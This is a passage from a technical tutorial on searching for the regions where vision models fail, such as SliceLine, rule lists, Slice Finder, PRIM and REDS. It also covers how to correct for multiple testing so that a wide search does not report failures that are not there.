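The candidate lies inside all three parents, so it has at most 40 pedestrians and 9 misses. SliceLine also sets a minimum support, by default 32 examples or 1% of the table, whichever is larger. The best possible result is therefore 9 misses among 32 pedestrians, which scores 1.99 at a weight of 0.95. "Far and dark" already scores 3.03, so if the tester wants only the best region, the search can discard the candidate and everything inside it without going back to the data. It also discards any candidate with a parent it has already ruled out.

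On a census table of 32,561 people with 14 descriptors, SliceLine took 5.6 seconds to search all combinations of up to three conditions, and at most 68 seconds with no limit on length. On a table of 192 million rows, only 209 of 76 million possible single conditions had enough support, and a cluster of computers searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes. On three other tables, which had thousands of frequent conditions or many correlated columns, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions, so the guarantee of finding the best region covers only descriptions up to that length.

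The same kind of search works on image descriptors, although none of these tables described images. *HiBug2* (2025), a tool for finding errors in vision models, also builds combinations one condition at a time, drops those with too few images and stops at a set depth. Slice Finder, an earlier tool introduced in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), lists regions with the fewest conditions first. Sagadeeva and Boehm criticise this ordering because a broad, mild weakness can hide a narrower and more serious one.

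Developers often repeat the search after they add data or retrain the model. *Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates*, by Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm, makes these repeat searches up to about ten times faster, partly by scoring the previous worst regions on the new data first. If retraining has not fixed those regions, their scores set a high threshold from the start, so the search can skip more branches.

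### Rule lists

A *rule list* is an ordered list of if-then rules in which the first rule that matches an example applies. CN2, a method from 1989, builds one by covering, as PRIM does to find several boxes, but finds each rule with beam search. To find each rule, PART, a later method that testers have applied to simulated images, grows part of a decision tree on the remaining examples, turns the leaf with the most examples into a rule, and discards the tree.

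Both methods were designed for prediction, so each rule gives the most common answer among its examples. For a detector that misses 28% of pedestrians in its worst region, the most common outcome is "detected" everywhere. A tester looking for failures needs the error rate of each rule instead. For the pedestrian example, a list might read:

1. If far and dark, the miss rate is 28%.
2. Otherwise, if dark, it is 5%.
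3. Otherwise, if far, it is 6%.
4. Otherwise, it is 2%.

Copying rule 2 into a safety document as "dark: 5%" would be a serious mistake, because the detector misses 12.7% of all pedestrians in the dark. The 5% applies only to the pedestrians rule 1 didn't cover, who are both near and in the dark.

In a rule list that Proença and colleagues give for 101 animals, the fifth rule classifies any animal without feathers as a mammal. It is right for all 41 animals it applies to because earlier rules have already removed the fish, insects, reptiles and other featherless non-mammals. In the whole table, 81 animals have no feathers and only about half of them are mammals.

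A rule's full meaning therefore includes the negation of every rule above it. A reader can keep track of this for rule 2 but not for rule 10, and changing an early rule changes the meaning of all the later ones. Before reporting a rule as a finding, a tester should measure the model's error rate on every image that meets the rule's conditions, including those that earlier rules cover, preferably in a confirmation set. Some rules will turn out to describe no weakness when measured this way.

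### Making each rule pay for itself

Adding rules nearly always improves the fit to the data used for the search, so a list needs some reason to stop. Proença and colleagues take theirs from data compression. Imagine sending a colleague the outcome for each pedestrian, missed or detected, when the colleague already has all the descriptors. With no rules, the most efficient code is based on the overall miss rate of 6%. A rule for "far and dark" allows a more efficient code for that region, but the message then has to include the rule. The *minimum description length* principle is to choose the list that gives the shortest total message:

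$$L(\text{rules}) + L(\text{outcomes} \mid \text{rules})$$

For a region of $n$ pedestrians, the number of bits saved on the outcomes is

$$n\left[\,p\log_2\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

The rule "far and dark" saves about 35 bits. If the table has twenty descriptors with two values each, stating the rule takes about 12 bits: 2.5 for the number of conditions, 7.6 to pick two descriptors out of twenty, and 1 for each value. The number of rules and the region's miss rate take another five or so. The rule saves about twice as many bits as it adds, so it belongs in the list. After that, no other combination of light and distance saves more bits than it adds, so the list above would shrink to its first rule.

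The same miss rate in a smaller region would not justify a rule. A rule covering 25 pedestrians, seven of them missed, would save about 9 bits, which is less than the 12 needed to state its conditions. Stating the conditions also takes more bits when there are more descriptors to choose from, since picking two out of forty takes two bits more than picking two out of twenty. This penalizes searching through more possibilities.

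This measure also separates the two regions that tied on weighted relative accuracy, since "far" saves only about 16 bits. But it rewards unusually low error rates as well as high ones, so a list may contain rules about where the model works well. A tester has to check whether each rule describes an error rate above or below the average.

Finding the shortest possible message is too hard for most real tables. SSD++, a program by Proença and colleagues, instead builds the list one rule at a time, using beam search to look for the rule that shortens the message most. On 54 datasets, it did better than earlier methods on quality, performance on new data and list length.

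### Several descriptions of the same errors

A search may report only one of several rules that fit about equally well. Bach tried his search for alternative descriptions on the same 27 non-vision tables, with up to three descriptors per description and five alternatives to each original. Each alternative had to leave out at least one, two or three of the descriptors in every earlier description.

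Both the match to the original description and the quality of the regions fell most at the first alternative and much less after that. So the original usually had some advantage, but the alternatives were close to one another, and a user could choose among them on other grounds. With beam search, finding the original took 13 seconds on average and finding each alternative took between 3.5 and 8 seconds, so looking for alternatives adds little time.

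How close the match looks depends on the measure. The search in Bach's *Subgroup Discovery with Small and Alternative Feature Sets* (2025) maximised the share of rows on which two descriptions agree, counting rows that both leave out. In the paper's plots, this share stays at roughly 80% or more. However, two regions that each hold 10% of the images and have none in common also agree on 80% of the images, because both leave those out. The *Jaccard similarity* avoids this problem by dividing the number of images in both regions by the number in at least one. It fell much further in the same experiments. Failure regions are usually small, so Jaccard similarity is the better measure for them.

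Short descriptions also lost little quality. Regions limited to one descriptor reached, on average, more than half the quality of those with no limit. On new data, allowing more than two descriptors barely improved any method except PRIM. For beam search, quality fell between the search data and new data by an average of 0.045 with one descriptor, 0.073 with up to three and 0.095 with no limit, on a scale where a perfect region scores 1. Many conditions in a long description are probably there because of noise.

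Two testers can therefore search the same errors and report different conditions that are both correct. To check whether they found the same weakness, they should compare the images their rules select, because rules that describe the same weakness may share no wording.

### PRIM, exhaustive search and rule lists compared

*Continuous descriptors* suit PRIM best, because it sets its own limits on each one. SliceLine and many other exhaustive searches first divide each descriptor into bins and allow only one bin per descriptor in a rule. In the earlier example, a detector fails where brightness is below 0.3 and distance is above 0.6. Ten equal bins per descriptor split this region into twelve cells, each with about ten of the 1,000 images. All twelve are below SliceLine's minimum support, so the search reports single conditions such as "brightness below 0.1" but not the combination. With four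 bins per descriptor, it finds the darkest and farthest cell, which covers about half the region. Because the results depend on bin width, a tester should try several.

Bach's comparison shows how these restrictions affect results on ordinary tables. All the methods below used weighted relative accuracy. The last column gives the average drop in quality on new data, using the same scale as before.

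| Method | Mean run time | Drop on new data |
|---|---|---|
| PRIM | 1.3 s | 0.068 |
| Beam search | 30 s | 0.095 |
| Exhaustive with bins (BSD) | 56 s | 0.041 |
| Exhaustive with bins (SD-Map) | 367 s | 0.042 |
| Solver without bins | 849 s | 0.122 |

On average, beam search found better regions than PRIM or either search with bins. Bach suggests that PRIM did worse because it must remove a fixed share of the rows at each step, while beam search can remove any number. The two searches with bins failed to finish within two days on five of the tables unless he limited the number of conditions.

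Rare regions are difficult for all of these methods. With 1,000 labels, SliceLine's default excludes any region with less than 3.2% of the images, and minimum description length rejects small regions unless their error rates are extreme. PRIM can peel down to a few images, but with little evidence for each cut. In a rule list, later rules apply only to the images that earlier rules didn't cover, so a rare failure missed early becomes harder to establish.

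When failures overlap, exhaustive search still measures each region on all its images. Given suitable bins, it can also find both of the separate regions that stalled PRIM in the earlier example, because it scores combinations directly. But its ten highest-scoring regions may all be variations on one weakness, such as "far and dark", "far, dark and adult", and "far, dark and dry". Covering prevents this repetition but distorts later results. If a detector also struggles with partly hidden pedestrians, and "far and dark" comes first in the list, the rule for hidden pedestrians is measured without those who were also far away in the dark, who may be the hardest cases.

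*Readability* depends on the use. A region from an exhaustive search limited to two or three conditions is the easiest to put in a test plan, because it means the same thing wherever it appears. The first PRIM box found is equally self-contained, but it may restrict many descriptors. A rule list assigns every image to exactly one rule, which helps an engineer who wants to know what kind of case a particular failure was.

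## Why a wide search reports failures that are not there

Suppose a table describes each image by twenty yes/no descriptors, and a search tries every combination of up to three conditions. It has

$$\binom{20}{1}2+\binom{20}{2}2^2+\binom{20}{3}2^3 = 40+760+9{,}120 = 9{,}920$$

regions to choose from. Suppose also that the model's errors have nothing to do with any of the descriptors, so there is no failure region to find. A tester who wants to rule out chance can compute a *p-value* for each region, which is the probability of seeing at least that many errors there if the region's true error rate were no higher than average. A 5% test reports every region with a p-value below 0.05. On average it will report about 5% of the 9,920 regions, or roughly 500 failures, in a model that has none.

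A search makes somewhat fewer false reports when regions are small, because errors come in whole numbers. With an average error rate of 10%, a region of 50 images needs at least ten errors to be reported. This happens by chance 2.5% of the time, so the search would still make hundreds of false reports.

### The worst region looks worse than it is

Reporting only the worst region can still report a failure that is not there. Suppose a tester measures 1,000 separate regions of 50 images each, all with a true error rate of 10%. A region has five errors on average, and the chance of 13 or more is about one in a thousand. The worst of the 1,000 regions therefore typically has 13 errors, a measured error rate of 26%. On 50 new images, the same region would have five errors on average.

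For $m$ regions of $n$ images each, a rough formula for this inflation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\times\sqrt{2\ln m}$$

The first factor is the noise in one measured rate, and the second is the effect of picking the largest of many rates. The number of regions matters less than their size because it appears inside a logarithm. With 10,000 regions instead of 1,000, the worst region typically has a measured failure rate of 30%. With 200 images in each of the 1,000 regions, the worst rate is typically about 17.5%.

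Selection also hides or exaggerates real weaknesses. If one of the thousand regions has a true error rate of 20%, twice that of the others, it ranks as the sole worst region in only about 13% of searches. When it does, its measured rate averages 29%, because it usually ranks worst only when its sample happens to contain more errors than expected.

### Checking on fresh images

The simplest remedy is a separate confirmation set. If the tester fixes a region before looking at the confirmation images, the region's error rate on them is correct on average and an ordinary statistical test is valid, however many candidates the search went through. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) recommends this when there are too many possible regions to list. The tester finds a manageable number of regions on one part of the data, for instance with a decision tree, and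 tests them on the other part.

The guarantee holds only for the first measurement on the confirmation images. A tester who changes a rule after seeing the result and measures it again on the same images is searching the confirmation set. Testing ten regions also gives ten chances of a false report, so the tester still needs to correct for ten candidates, though not for 9,920.

### Limiting the chance of any false report

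The *Bonferroni correction* limits the *familywise error rate*, the chance of even one false report, by dividing the permitted rate by the number of candidates. To keep that chance at or below 5% with 9,920 candidates, a tester reports only regions with a p-value below 0.05/9,920, or about 0.000005. The limit holds however much the regions overlap, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

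The divisor must be the number of regions the search could have reported. A beam search may score only a few hundred, but the errors determine which ones it scores, so the unscored regions count too.

In the example with an average error rate of 10%, a region of 50 images now needs 17 errors to pass instead of ten. Correcting for all 250 billion boxes in the earlier example of two numerical descriptors raises the requirement only to 26 errors, and a region with a true error rate of 60% would still pass nine times out of ten. A region with a true rate of 30% would almost never pass at that threshold, and would pass just 32% of the time even with only 9,920 candidates. Borgwardt (2016) wrote on a slide for a seminar in Basel that this kind of correction leaves a pattern search with no statistical power (the ability to detect real effects), which is too pessimistic for severe failures.

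Splitting the data can do worse than applying Bonferroni to all the images. Suppose the mild region holds 50 of 1,000 images, and the tester splits the images evenly between a search set and a confirmation set, leaving 25 of the region's images in each. If all the candidates are this size and the ten with the most errors go forward, the region is among them about 37% of the time. It then needs at least eight errors in the 25 confirmation images, which it reaches 49% of the time, so it passes both steps about 18% of the time. Bonferroni on all the images finds the region more often, but it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the error rate. Any region of 50 images that passes has a measured rate of at least 34%, while this region's true rate is 30%, so the tester still needs fresh images to find out how bad the weakness is.

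A tester can ignore some candidates without losing any findings. Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues (2015) explain in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* that each region has a smallest attainable p-value, which depends on its size. If the model gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, the smallest p-value a region of five images can have is about 0.000009, when all five are wrong. A region of that size can never pass the limit above, so the tester can leave it out of the count, which makes the limit less strict for the rest.

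### Shuffling the errors

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when regions overlap. If nearly all the dark images are also dry, "dark" and "dark and dry" are almost the same region, but the correction counts them as two. A *permutation test* accounts for the overlap.

The tester shuffles the column of errors so that each image receives the outcome of some other image. This breaks any connection between the errors and the descriptors but leaves the descriptors, and so the overlaps, unchanged. The tester then repeats the whole search and records the best result. Doing this many times shows how good the best result tends to be when there is nothing to find, and the tester reports only regions in the real data that beat 95% of those results. In the version by the statisticians Westfall and Young, which Llinares López and colleagues use, the "best result" is the smallest p-value.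 If the search ranked regions by error rate alone, nearly every shuffled table would contain some tiny region with a rate of 100%, which no real region could beat.

This limits the familywise error rate, as Bonferroni does, and usually detects more. The tester does not have to count the candidates, so it also works for PRIM. The drawback is computing time, because Llinares López and colleagues found that reliable results take about 1,000 to 10,000 shuffles. Running 1,000 shuffles would take 22 minutes with PRIM, which averaged 1.3 seconds on Bach's tables, and four days with one of the exhaustive searches, which averaged six minutes. The algorithm by Llinares López and colleagues avoids repeating the full search for every shuffle.

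### Limiting the share of false reports

A developer who plans to look into each reported region can usually live with a few false ones. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of reported regions that are not real, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits it. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

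and reports that region and all those before it. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure divides these limits by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, so that the guarantee holds for any kind of dependence between the regions.

The table shows invented results for ten regions at α = 5%. The five regions not shown all have p-values above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
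|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |

Bonferroni reports two regions and Benjamini-Hochberg reports five. The third region misses its own limit, but Benjamini-Hochberg still reports it because the fifth meets its limit. Benjamini-Yekutieli reports only one, fewer than Bonferroni, even though Bonferroni has the stronger guarantee. With 9,920 candidates, Benjamini-Yekutieli divides the Benjamini-Hochberg limits by 9.8, so it is worth using only when a search finds many regions.

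A search for errors can usually do without it. Benjamini-Hochberg also works when p-values depend on each other positively, meaning roughly that a region is more likely to look bad when another one does. Cherian and Candès proved that yes-or-no outcomes produce this kind of dependence however the regions overlap. Their result holds for large samples, when the overall error rate is known in advance and no region is vanishingly small. They also tested the procedure on census data with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, and the actual rate stayed well below that in all three tasks, including two that broke the proof's assumptions.

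### Bounds that hold for every region at once

Cherian and Candès also developed a method that gives each region a lower bound on its excess error, such as "at least four points above average". All the bounds hold at once with a chosen probability, say 95%, so a tester can pick a region for any reason after seeing all the results and its bound still holds. Upper bounds work the same way and let a tester state that the model is not much worse than average in some region, which the corrections above cannot do.

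The method relies on the *bootstrap*, which imitates the drawing of a new sample by picking images at random from the existing one, with repeats. For each such resample, the program computes how far every region's excess error has moved from its original value, scales the change according to the region's size, and records the largest. The level $t^*$ that this largest change stays below in 95% of resamples then sets the margin for all the regions:

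$$\text{lower bound} = \hat\epsilon - t^*\,\frac{\hat s}{\hat P^2}$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the region's measured excess error, $\hat P$ is its share of the images and $\hat s$ is the scaling factor.

If $\hat s$ is the same for all regions, the margin for a region with 10% of the images is a hundred times as wide as the whole table's, which makes the bound useless. Cherian and Candès therefore let $\hat s$ shrink with the region until the region reaches a minimum share of the images, such as 1%. At 1%, the margin is ten times as wide as the whole table's, as ordinary sampling noise would give. Below the minimum, halving the region makes the margin four times as wide, so rare failures are the hardest to establish with this method too.

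The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In a simulation with yes-or-no outcomes, bounds meant to all hold at once 90% of the time did so in 82% of trials with 100 examples, 87% with 800 and 91% with 1,600. The theorem covers all possible boxes, but the version with adjusted margins has to check each region separately. If each descriptor's limits are restricted to eleven evenly spaced values, there are 3,025 boxes on two descriptors and more than 500 million on five.

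### Repeated frames from one video

In their usual form, all of these methods treat each image as independent evidence, but frames from a video are not independent, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next.

Suppose a region's 50 images are five clips of ten frames each. The model misses the pedestrian in either all ten frames of a clip or none, and each clip has a 10% chance of being missed. At least one clip is missed 41% of the time, which gives the region ten or more errors, enough to pass the ordinary 5% test. At least two are missed 8% of the time, which gives it 20 or more errors, enough to pass the Bonferroni limit for 9,920 candidates. That limit should let a given region through only about once in 200,000 tries.

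Shuffling individual frames doesn't help because it scatters the ten linked errors over the whole table, which makes the shuffled data look much less noisy than the real data. Splitting frames at random doesn't help either, because neighbouring frames end up in both sets and the same accident then appears in the confirmation set. The tester should instead shuffle, resample and split whole clips, or whole drives if the same people and streets reappear across clips. The number of clips then matters more than the number of frames.

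### Slice Finder

Slice Finder, the tool introduced in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, builds a correction for multiple testing into the search. It compares the average *loss* inside a region with the average loss in the rest of the data. The loss is a score that penalises wrong answers more when the model was confident in them. The region has to pass two checks. The first is Welch's t-test, a standard test for whether two averages differ when the groups vary by different amounts. The second is a minimum *effect size*:

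$$\phi = \sqrt2\;\frac{\text{loss in region} - \text{loss elsewhere}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{region}}^2+\sigma_{\text{elsewhere}}^2}}$$

The effect size expresses the difference in loss in units of the typical spread of individual losses. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The search needs this check as well as a significance test because a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large region.

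The search works as follows.

1. Start with all regions that have one condition.
2. Compute each region's effect size and set aside those below the threshold, for example 0.4.
3. Test the remaining regions for significance, starting with the largest.
4. Report the regions that pass, and do not divide them further.
5. Add one more condition to each of the other regions and go back to step 2, until the search has found as many regions as the user asked for.

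Slice Finder tests for significance with *alpha-investing*. The search starts with a budget of error probability, uses some of it on each test, and gains more whenever a result is significant. Unlike Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg, this does not require the number of tests in advance, so a user can keep exploring. It limits the expected number of false reports divided by the expected number of all reports, which differs slightly from the false discovery rate. Slice Finder uses its whole budget on every test, on the assumption that the real weaknesses come first, so, taken literally, one non-significant result leaves nothing for the remaining tests.

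The order of the steps is a further problem, because the effect-size check leaves only regions that already look bad for the significance test. In a region of eight examples, an effect size of 0.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.15, so about a third of the regions of this size that pass the first check with no real weakness will also pass a 5% test. This hardly matters in large regions, since an effect size of 0.4 in a hundred examples is already strong evidence. But on a table of 984 credit card transactions, the regions that Slice Finder accepted held an average of 7.9 transactions, and those it rejected held 8.4.

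On a census table of about 30,000 people, the regions were much larger and easier to interpret. The ten largest included "no capital gains and a master's degree" and "no capital gains and education level 14". Both regions contained 1,368 people and had the same effect size, almost certainly because level 14 is the code for a master's degree. Such duplicates also make a low false discovery rate less reassuring. If 18 of 20 reported regions are versions of one real weakness and the other two are false, only 10% of the reports are false, but two of the three distinct findings are wrong.

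The paper also compares alpha-investing with Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg, but its description of the results contradicts itself. In one sentence, alpha-investing and Benjamini-Hochberg have a higher false discovery rate "than BH", which was apparently meant to be Bonferroni. In another, Bonferroni has a high false discovery rate. The second statement conflicts with Bonferroni's guarantee, which limits the chance of making any false report. The false discovery rate is the average share of reports that are false. That share is at most 100%, and it is zero when no report is false, so its average cannot exceed the chance of at least one false report, as Cherian and Candès also note. With valid p-values and a 5% limit, Bonferroni's false discovery rate is therefore at most 5%. It could be higher if the individual tests were unreliable, as t-tests on eight examples may well be, but a writing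 error is more likely. Bonferroni's usual weakness is missing real regions.

### Differences that are real but unhelpful

A developer may learn nothing new from a region that passes a valid test. In *Expect the Unexpected*, van Leeuwen and Ukkonen object that the usual tests compare a region with a random subset of the data, but regions defined by conditions are nothing like random subsets. Descriptors in real data are related to each other and to the outcome in many ways, so a large share of the possible regions differ from the average.

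They measured this on 13 non-vision tables, using regions defined by up to three conditions and containing at least 5% of the rows. In a census table, about 1.3% of the regions had an average outcome at least 0.2 standard deviations above the overall average. Among random subsets of the same sizes, the estimated share was one in 10³². The gap was much smaller in the other tables, and two tables had no gap for small effects. But in most tables, a test against random subsets would find many significant regions.

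The experiment is consistent with the guarantee that, if the errors are unrelated to the descriptors, a permutation test will produce a false report in no more than 5% of searches. The objection is that testers rarely need to know whether the errors are unrelated to the descriptors. In the earlier pedestrian counts, "dark" would test as a significant weakness, although the excess misses all come from far pedestrians. Van Leeuwen and Ukkonen accept that significance tests help remove obvious false finds, and propose testing the whole set of possible descriptions instead of individual regions.

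One remedy is to compare each region with its simpler versions as well as with the average. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) describes tests for whether an extra condition improves a rule. Suppose the detector misses 28 of 100 far pedestrians in the dark, and 70 of those 100 appear in dry weather, of whom it misses 22. Adding "dry" raises the miss rate from 28% to 31%, but a difference that size between the dry and wet cases could easily be chance, so "dry" should be dropped. Comparing "dark" with "far and dark" in the same way shows that "dark" alone is too broad.

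Proença and colleagues build the correction into the score. They show that their description-length criterion is equivalent to a Bayesian test of each new rule plus a penalty for the number of competing rules.

Cherian and Candès instead require a minimum difference. In a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, they looked for groups whose false alarm rate was more than five percentage points above average. This excludes differences too small to matter, but a condition such as "dark" can still exceed the threshold as a by-product of another weakness. A developer cannot use any of these approaches to determine whether darkness causes the failures or merely accompanies an unrecorded cause.

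### What to expect from a search

The error rates of selected regions should fall on fresh images, most of all for small regions picked from many candidates. A region can still be a real weakness after its error rate drops. In the example of the thousand regions, the real weakness's error rate drops from 29% to 20%, which is still twice the rate of the others.

*Rules from a wide search can be expected to contain irrelevant conditions.* Of the 100 far pedestrians in the dark, the detector missed 28. If 18 other yes/no descriptors each divide this group in half at random, the worst of the 36 halves will typically have a miss rate of about 37%, so a search that uses only error rates will add a meaningless condition. A search that uses weighted relative accuracy would reject that condition because it halves the group, but would accept one that removes just a few pedestrians the detector happened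 to find. In an extreme case from medical data, *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026) shows a rule with 28 conditions on different genes that selects a group of six. After the study's pruning step removed conditions, the group still had six members, and its score changed only from 19.105 to 19.104.

The regions a search finds are likely to change from one sample to the next, especially when each step of the search depends on the one before. When rerun on a random tenth of the census table, Slice Finder recovered more than half of the ten regions it had found in the full table. A version of the tool based on decision trees recovered none of its original ten, even from larger samples.

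Scores that ignore region size are likely to favour tiny regions. If the true error rate is 10%, a region of two images has a 1% chance of containing only errors. Among 1,000 such regions, about ten will show an error rate of 100% and rank above a real failure region of 50 images with an error rate of 60%.

*Separate failures should often appear merged, or not appear at all.* A broad region such as "dark" can combine pedestrians missed on unlit streets with pedestrians missed in headlight glare, and the two problems may need different remedies. Strict corrections also make a search miss real weaknesses. If a model has two separate weaknesses, each with the 32% chance of passing the Bonferroni correction calculated above, a search will report both only about 10% of the time and exactly one about 43% of the time. A tester could easily take that one for the model's only weakness.

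## What happens to PRIM when labels are few

Take a region that holds 2% of all images, where a vision model errs on 30% compared with 10% overall. A tester who has named this region in advance can check it with a one-sided 5% test. The usual target is a *power* of 80%, which means that the test detects the difference in 80% of samples. If $p_0$ is the overall error rate and $p_1$ the rate in the region, a normal approximation gives the number of images the tester needs from the region:

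$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

Here $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power, and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a single 5% test, so $n$ is about 20. With a Bonferroni correction for a million candidate regions, $z_\alpha$ rises to 5.33 and $n$ to about 100. Only one random image in fifty falls in the region, so the single test requires labelling roughly 1,000 images, and the corrected test roughly 5,000.

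Both figures are too low. Errors come in whole numbers, and at a 10% error rate high counts are more common than the normal curve implies. With 100 images and the correction for a million candidates, the exact power is only 54%. The binomial distribution gives these requirements:

| | Images, approximate | Images, exact | Errors needed to pass | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test | 20 | 25 | 6 | 1,250 |
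| A million candidates | 99 | 130 | 35 | 6,500 |

The last column gives the number of labels that yields enough images from the region on average. A 90% chance of getting at least 25 such images requires about 1,600 labels.

Finding the region with PRIM takes far more labels than confirming it. At the first peel, a strip outside the region has a true error rate of 9.6%, and a strip cut on an irrelevant descriptor has the average rate of 10%. With 1,000 labels and strips of 5%, the measured rate in a strip has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, about ten times the gap. Reducing the standard deviation to the size of the gap would take about 108,000 labels, so the first cuts are close to random. The gap widens as the box shrinks, but the strips also get smaller. Reaching a box with 2% of the images takes 77 peels, and even if every cut is right, that box holds about 20 labeled images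 and six errors.

### REDS

*REDS* (Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios; Arzamasov and Böhm, 2021) deals with the shortage by putting a second model between the labels and PRIM. The method is designed for scenario discovery, which looks for the conditions under which a simulated system, such as an electricity grid, behaves in a particular way. Labels are scarce there too, because one simulation run can take hours or days.

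1. Train an accurate model on the few labelled points, for example a *random forest*, which averages the votes of many decision trees grown on random resamples of the data.
2. Draw many new points, by default 100,000, from the same distribution as the original ones.
3. Let the forest label the new points, either with yes or no or with a probability.
4. Run PRIM on the new points alone.

The forest takes only the descriptors as input, so for a vision model the new points would be combinations of descriptors such as brightness and distance, without images.

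The argument for REDS concerns the error in each strip's measured rate. Plain PRIM's estimate is right on average but noisy, since its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/n$ for a strip with $n$ labelled points and a true rate of $\mu$. With enough new points, the estimate from the forest has almost no sampling noise, but it is off by however much the forest is wrong about that strip. REDS should therefore make fewer bad cuts if, for most strips,

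$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu-\mu_{\text{forest}})^2\right] < \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}$$

The right-hand side grows as peeling goes on. In the earlier example with 1,000 labels and an overall error rate of 16%, the forest's typical error has to be below 5.2 percentage points at the first peel. After 20 correct peels, it only has to be below 10.5 points on an irrelevant strip, because plain PRIM has just 18 images in that strip.

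An earlier version of the paper, *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019), checks this on a function with five inputs. The outcome is positive when the first input is above 0.6 and the second above 0.8, which is true for 8% of points, and 0.2% of the labels are wrong. With 400 labelled points, a strip at the top of the irrelevant third input holds about 20 of them. Plain PRIM's estimate of the share of positives in that strip had a typical error of 6.0 percentage points. With the forest and 100,000 new points, the error was 1.4 percentage points. The forest's estimate was better in nine of the ten strips that PRIM compares at its first peel. The forest can make better estimates from the same 400 labels because it also uses points outside the strip, which are just as informative when the third input makes no difference.

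Smaller errors explain only part of REDS's advantage. The dissertation *Comprehensible and Robust Knowledge Discovery from Small Datasets* (Arzamasov, 2020) repeats the check on "morris", a function with twenty inputs. The forest's error was larger than plain PRIM's in all forty strips, yet REDS found much better boxes. Three of the strips had clearly lower true rates than the others. The original labels ranked a strip other than these three lowest in 26% of cases, while the forest did so in only 0.3%. PRIM depends on the order of the strips, and a forest can get that order right even if it is wrong by a similar amount everywhere.

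### Nine positive points

In the 2019 version, a run on only 100 labelled points from the same five-input function shows how plain PRIM fails. Only nine points were true positives, too few to fill the whole range of the irrelevant inputs, so some edges contained no positives by chance, and PRIM cut there. One mislabelled negative point also kept PRIM from tightening the limits on the two useful inputs until late in the search. PRIM then stopped at its minimum of 20 points. At least 11 of those could not be true positives, so the final box had to be too large.

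When the forest labelled 1,000 new points, PRIM found a box much closer to the true one. The new points filled the gaps along the irrelevant inputs and gave PRIM enough data to keep peeling.

### Results on 33 data sources

Both versions of the paper test the method on 32 mathematical functions and one simulation of an electricity grid, with 50 repetitions for each. In the 2019 version, with 400 labelled points, plain PRIM restricted an average of 2.78 irrelevant inputs across the 19 functions that have them, compared with 0.1 for PRIM with the forest. These averages count only restricted inputs beyond the number of useful ones, so an irrelevant input restricted in place of a useful one is not counted. The same version also measures how much boxes from different samples of the same function overlap. Their Jaccard similarity by volume was 42.6% for plain PRIM and 53.3% with the forest.

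The 2021 version counts irrelevant limits directly and gets nearly the same figures. It also adds a stronger baseline, PRIM with the strip size α chosen by cross-validation from seven values between 3% and 20%. The results below are for 400 labelled points. XGBoost is another model made of decision trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

| Method | Positives in final box | Overlap between samples | Inputs restricted | Irrelevant inputs restricted |
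|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM, α = 5% | 81.1% | 42.7% | 7.75 | 2.77 |
| PRIM, α tuned | 85.9% | 47.3% | 4.32 | 0.33 |
| REDS with random forest | 91.3% | 53.4% | 3.72 | 0.11 |
| REDS with XGBoost | 92.6% | 53.6% | 3.57 | 0.10 |

Tuning α removes most of the irrelevant limits without a second model and takes only a few extra runs of PRIM, so a tester with few labels should try it first. Compared with tuned PRIM, the forest mainly makes the boxes purer and more stable from one sample to the next.

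The 2019 version puts the saving in labels at about 75%, because PRIM with the forest did about as well with 400 points as the older methods did with 1,600. The 2021 version puts it at 50 to 75%, depending on the measure of quality. Most of the difference is probably due to the stronger competitor in the 2021 version, tuned PRIM, which did about as well with 800 points as untuned PRIM had done with 1,600.

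REDS improved more on tuned PRIM when there were more inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between the number of inputs and the improvement. REDS also tolerated wrong labels. When Arzamasov and Böhm randomly flipped a share of the labels in the grid simulation, the forest improved the results at every noise level below 50%, where the labels are pure chance.

### Does this carry over to vision models?

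For most of these functions, the inputs determine the outcome, so a region can consist almost entirely of positives. A vision model, however, might err on only 30% of the images in its failure region. If the forest gives yes-or-no labels with a cutoff at 50%, an ideal forest would label every image in that region "no error", and PRIM would have nothing to find. In the earlier example, where the error rate is 60% in the region and 10% elsewhere, the same cutoff would help because it would turn these rates into 100% and 0%.

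The forest's probabilities are therefore the better choice for a tester looking for milder weaknesses. But the very low count of irrelevant limits comes from yes-or-no labels. With probabilities, the 2019 version reports 0.37 irrelevant limits for 400 points and 0.71 for 1,600. Positive outcomes were also common, at 8% to 67% of the points depending on the function. None of these experiments tested a region as rare and as mild as the one at the start of this section.

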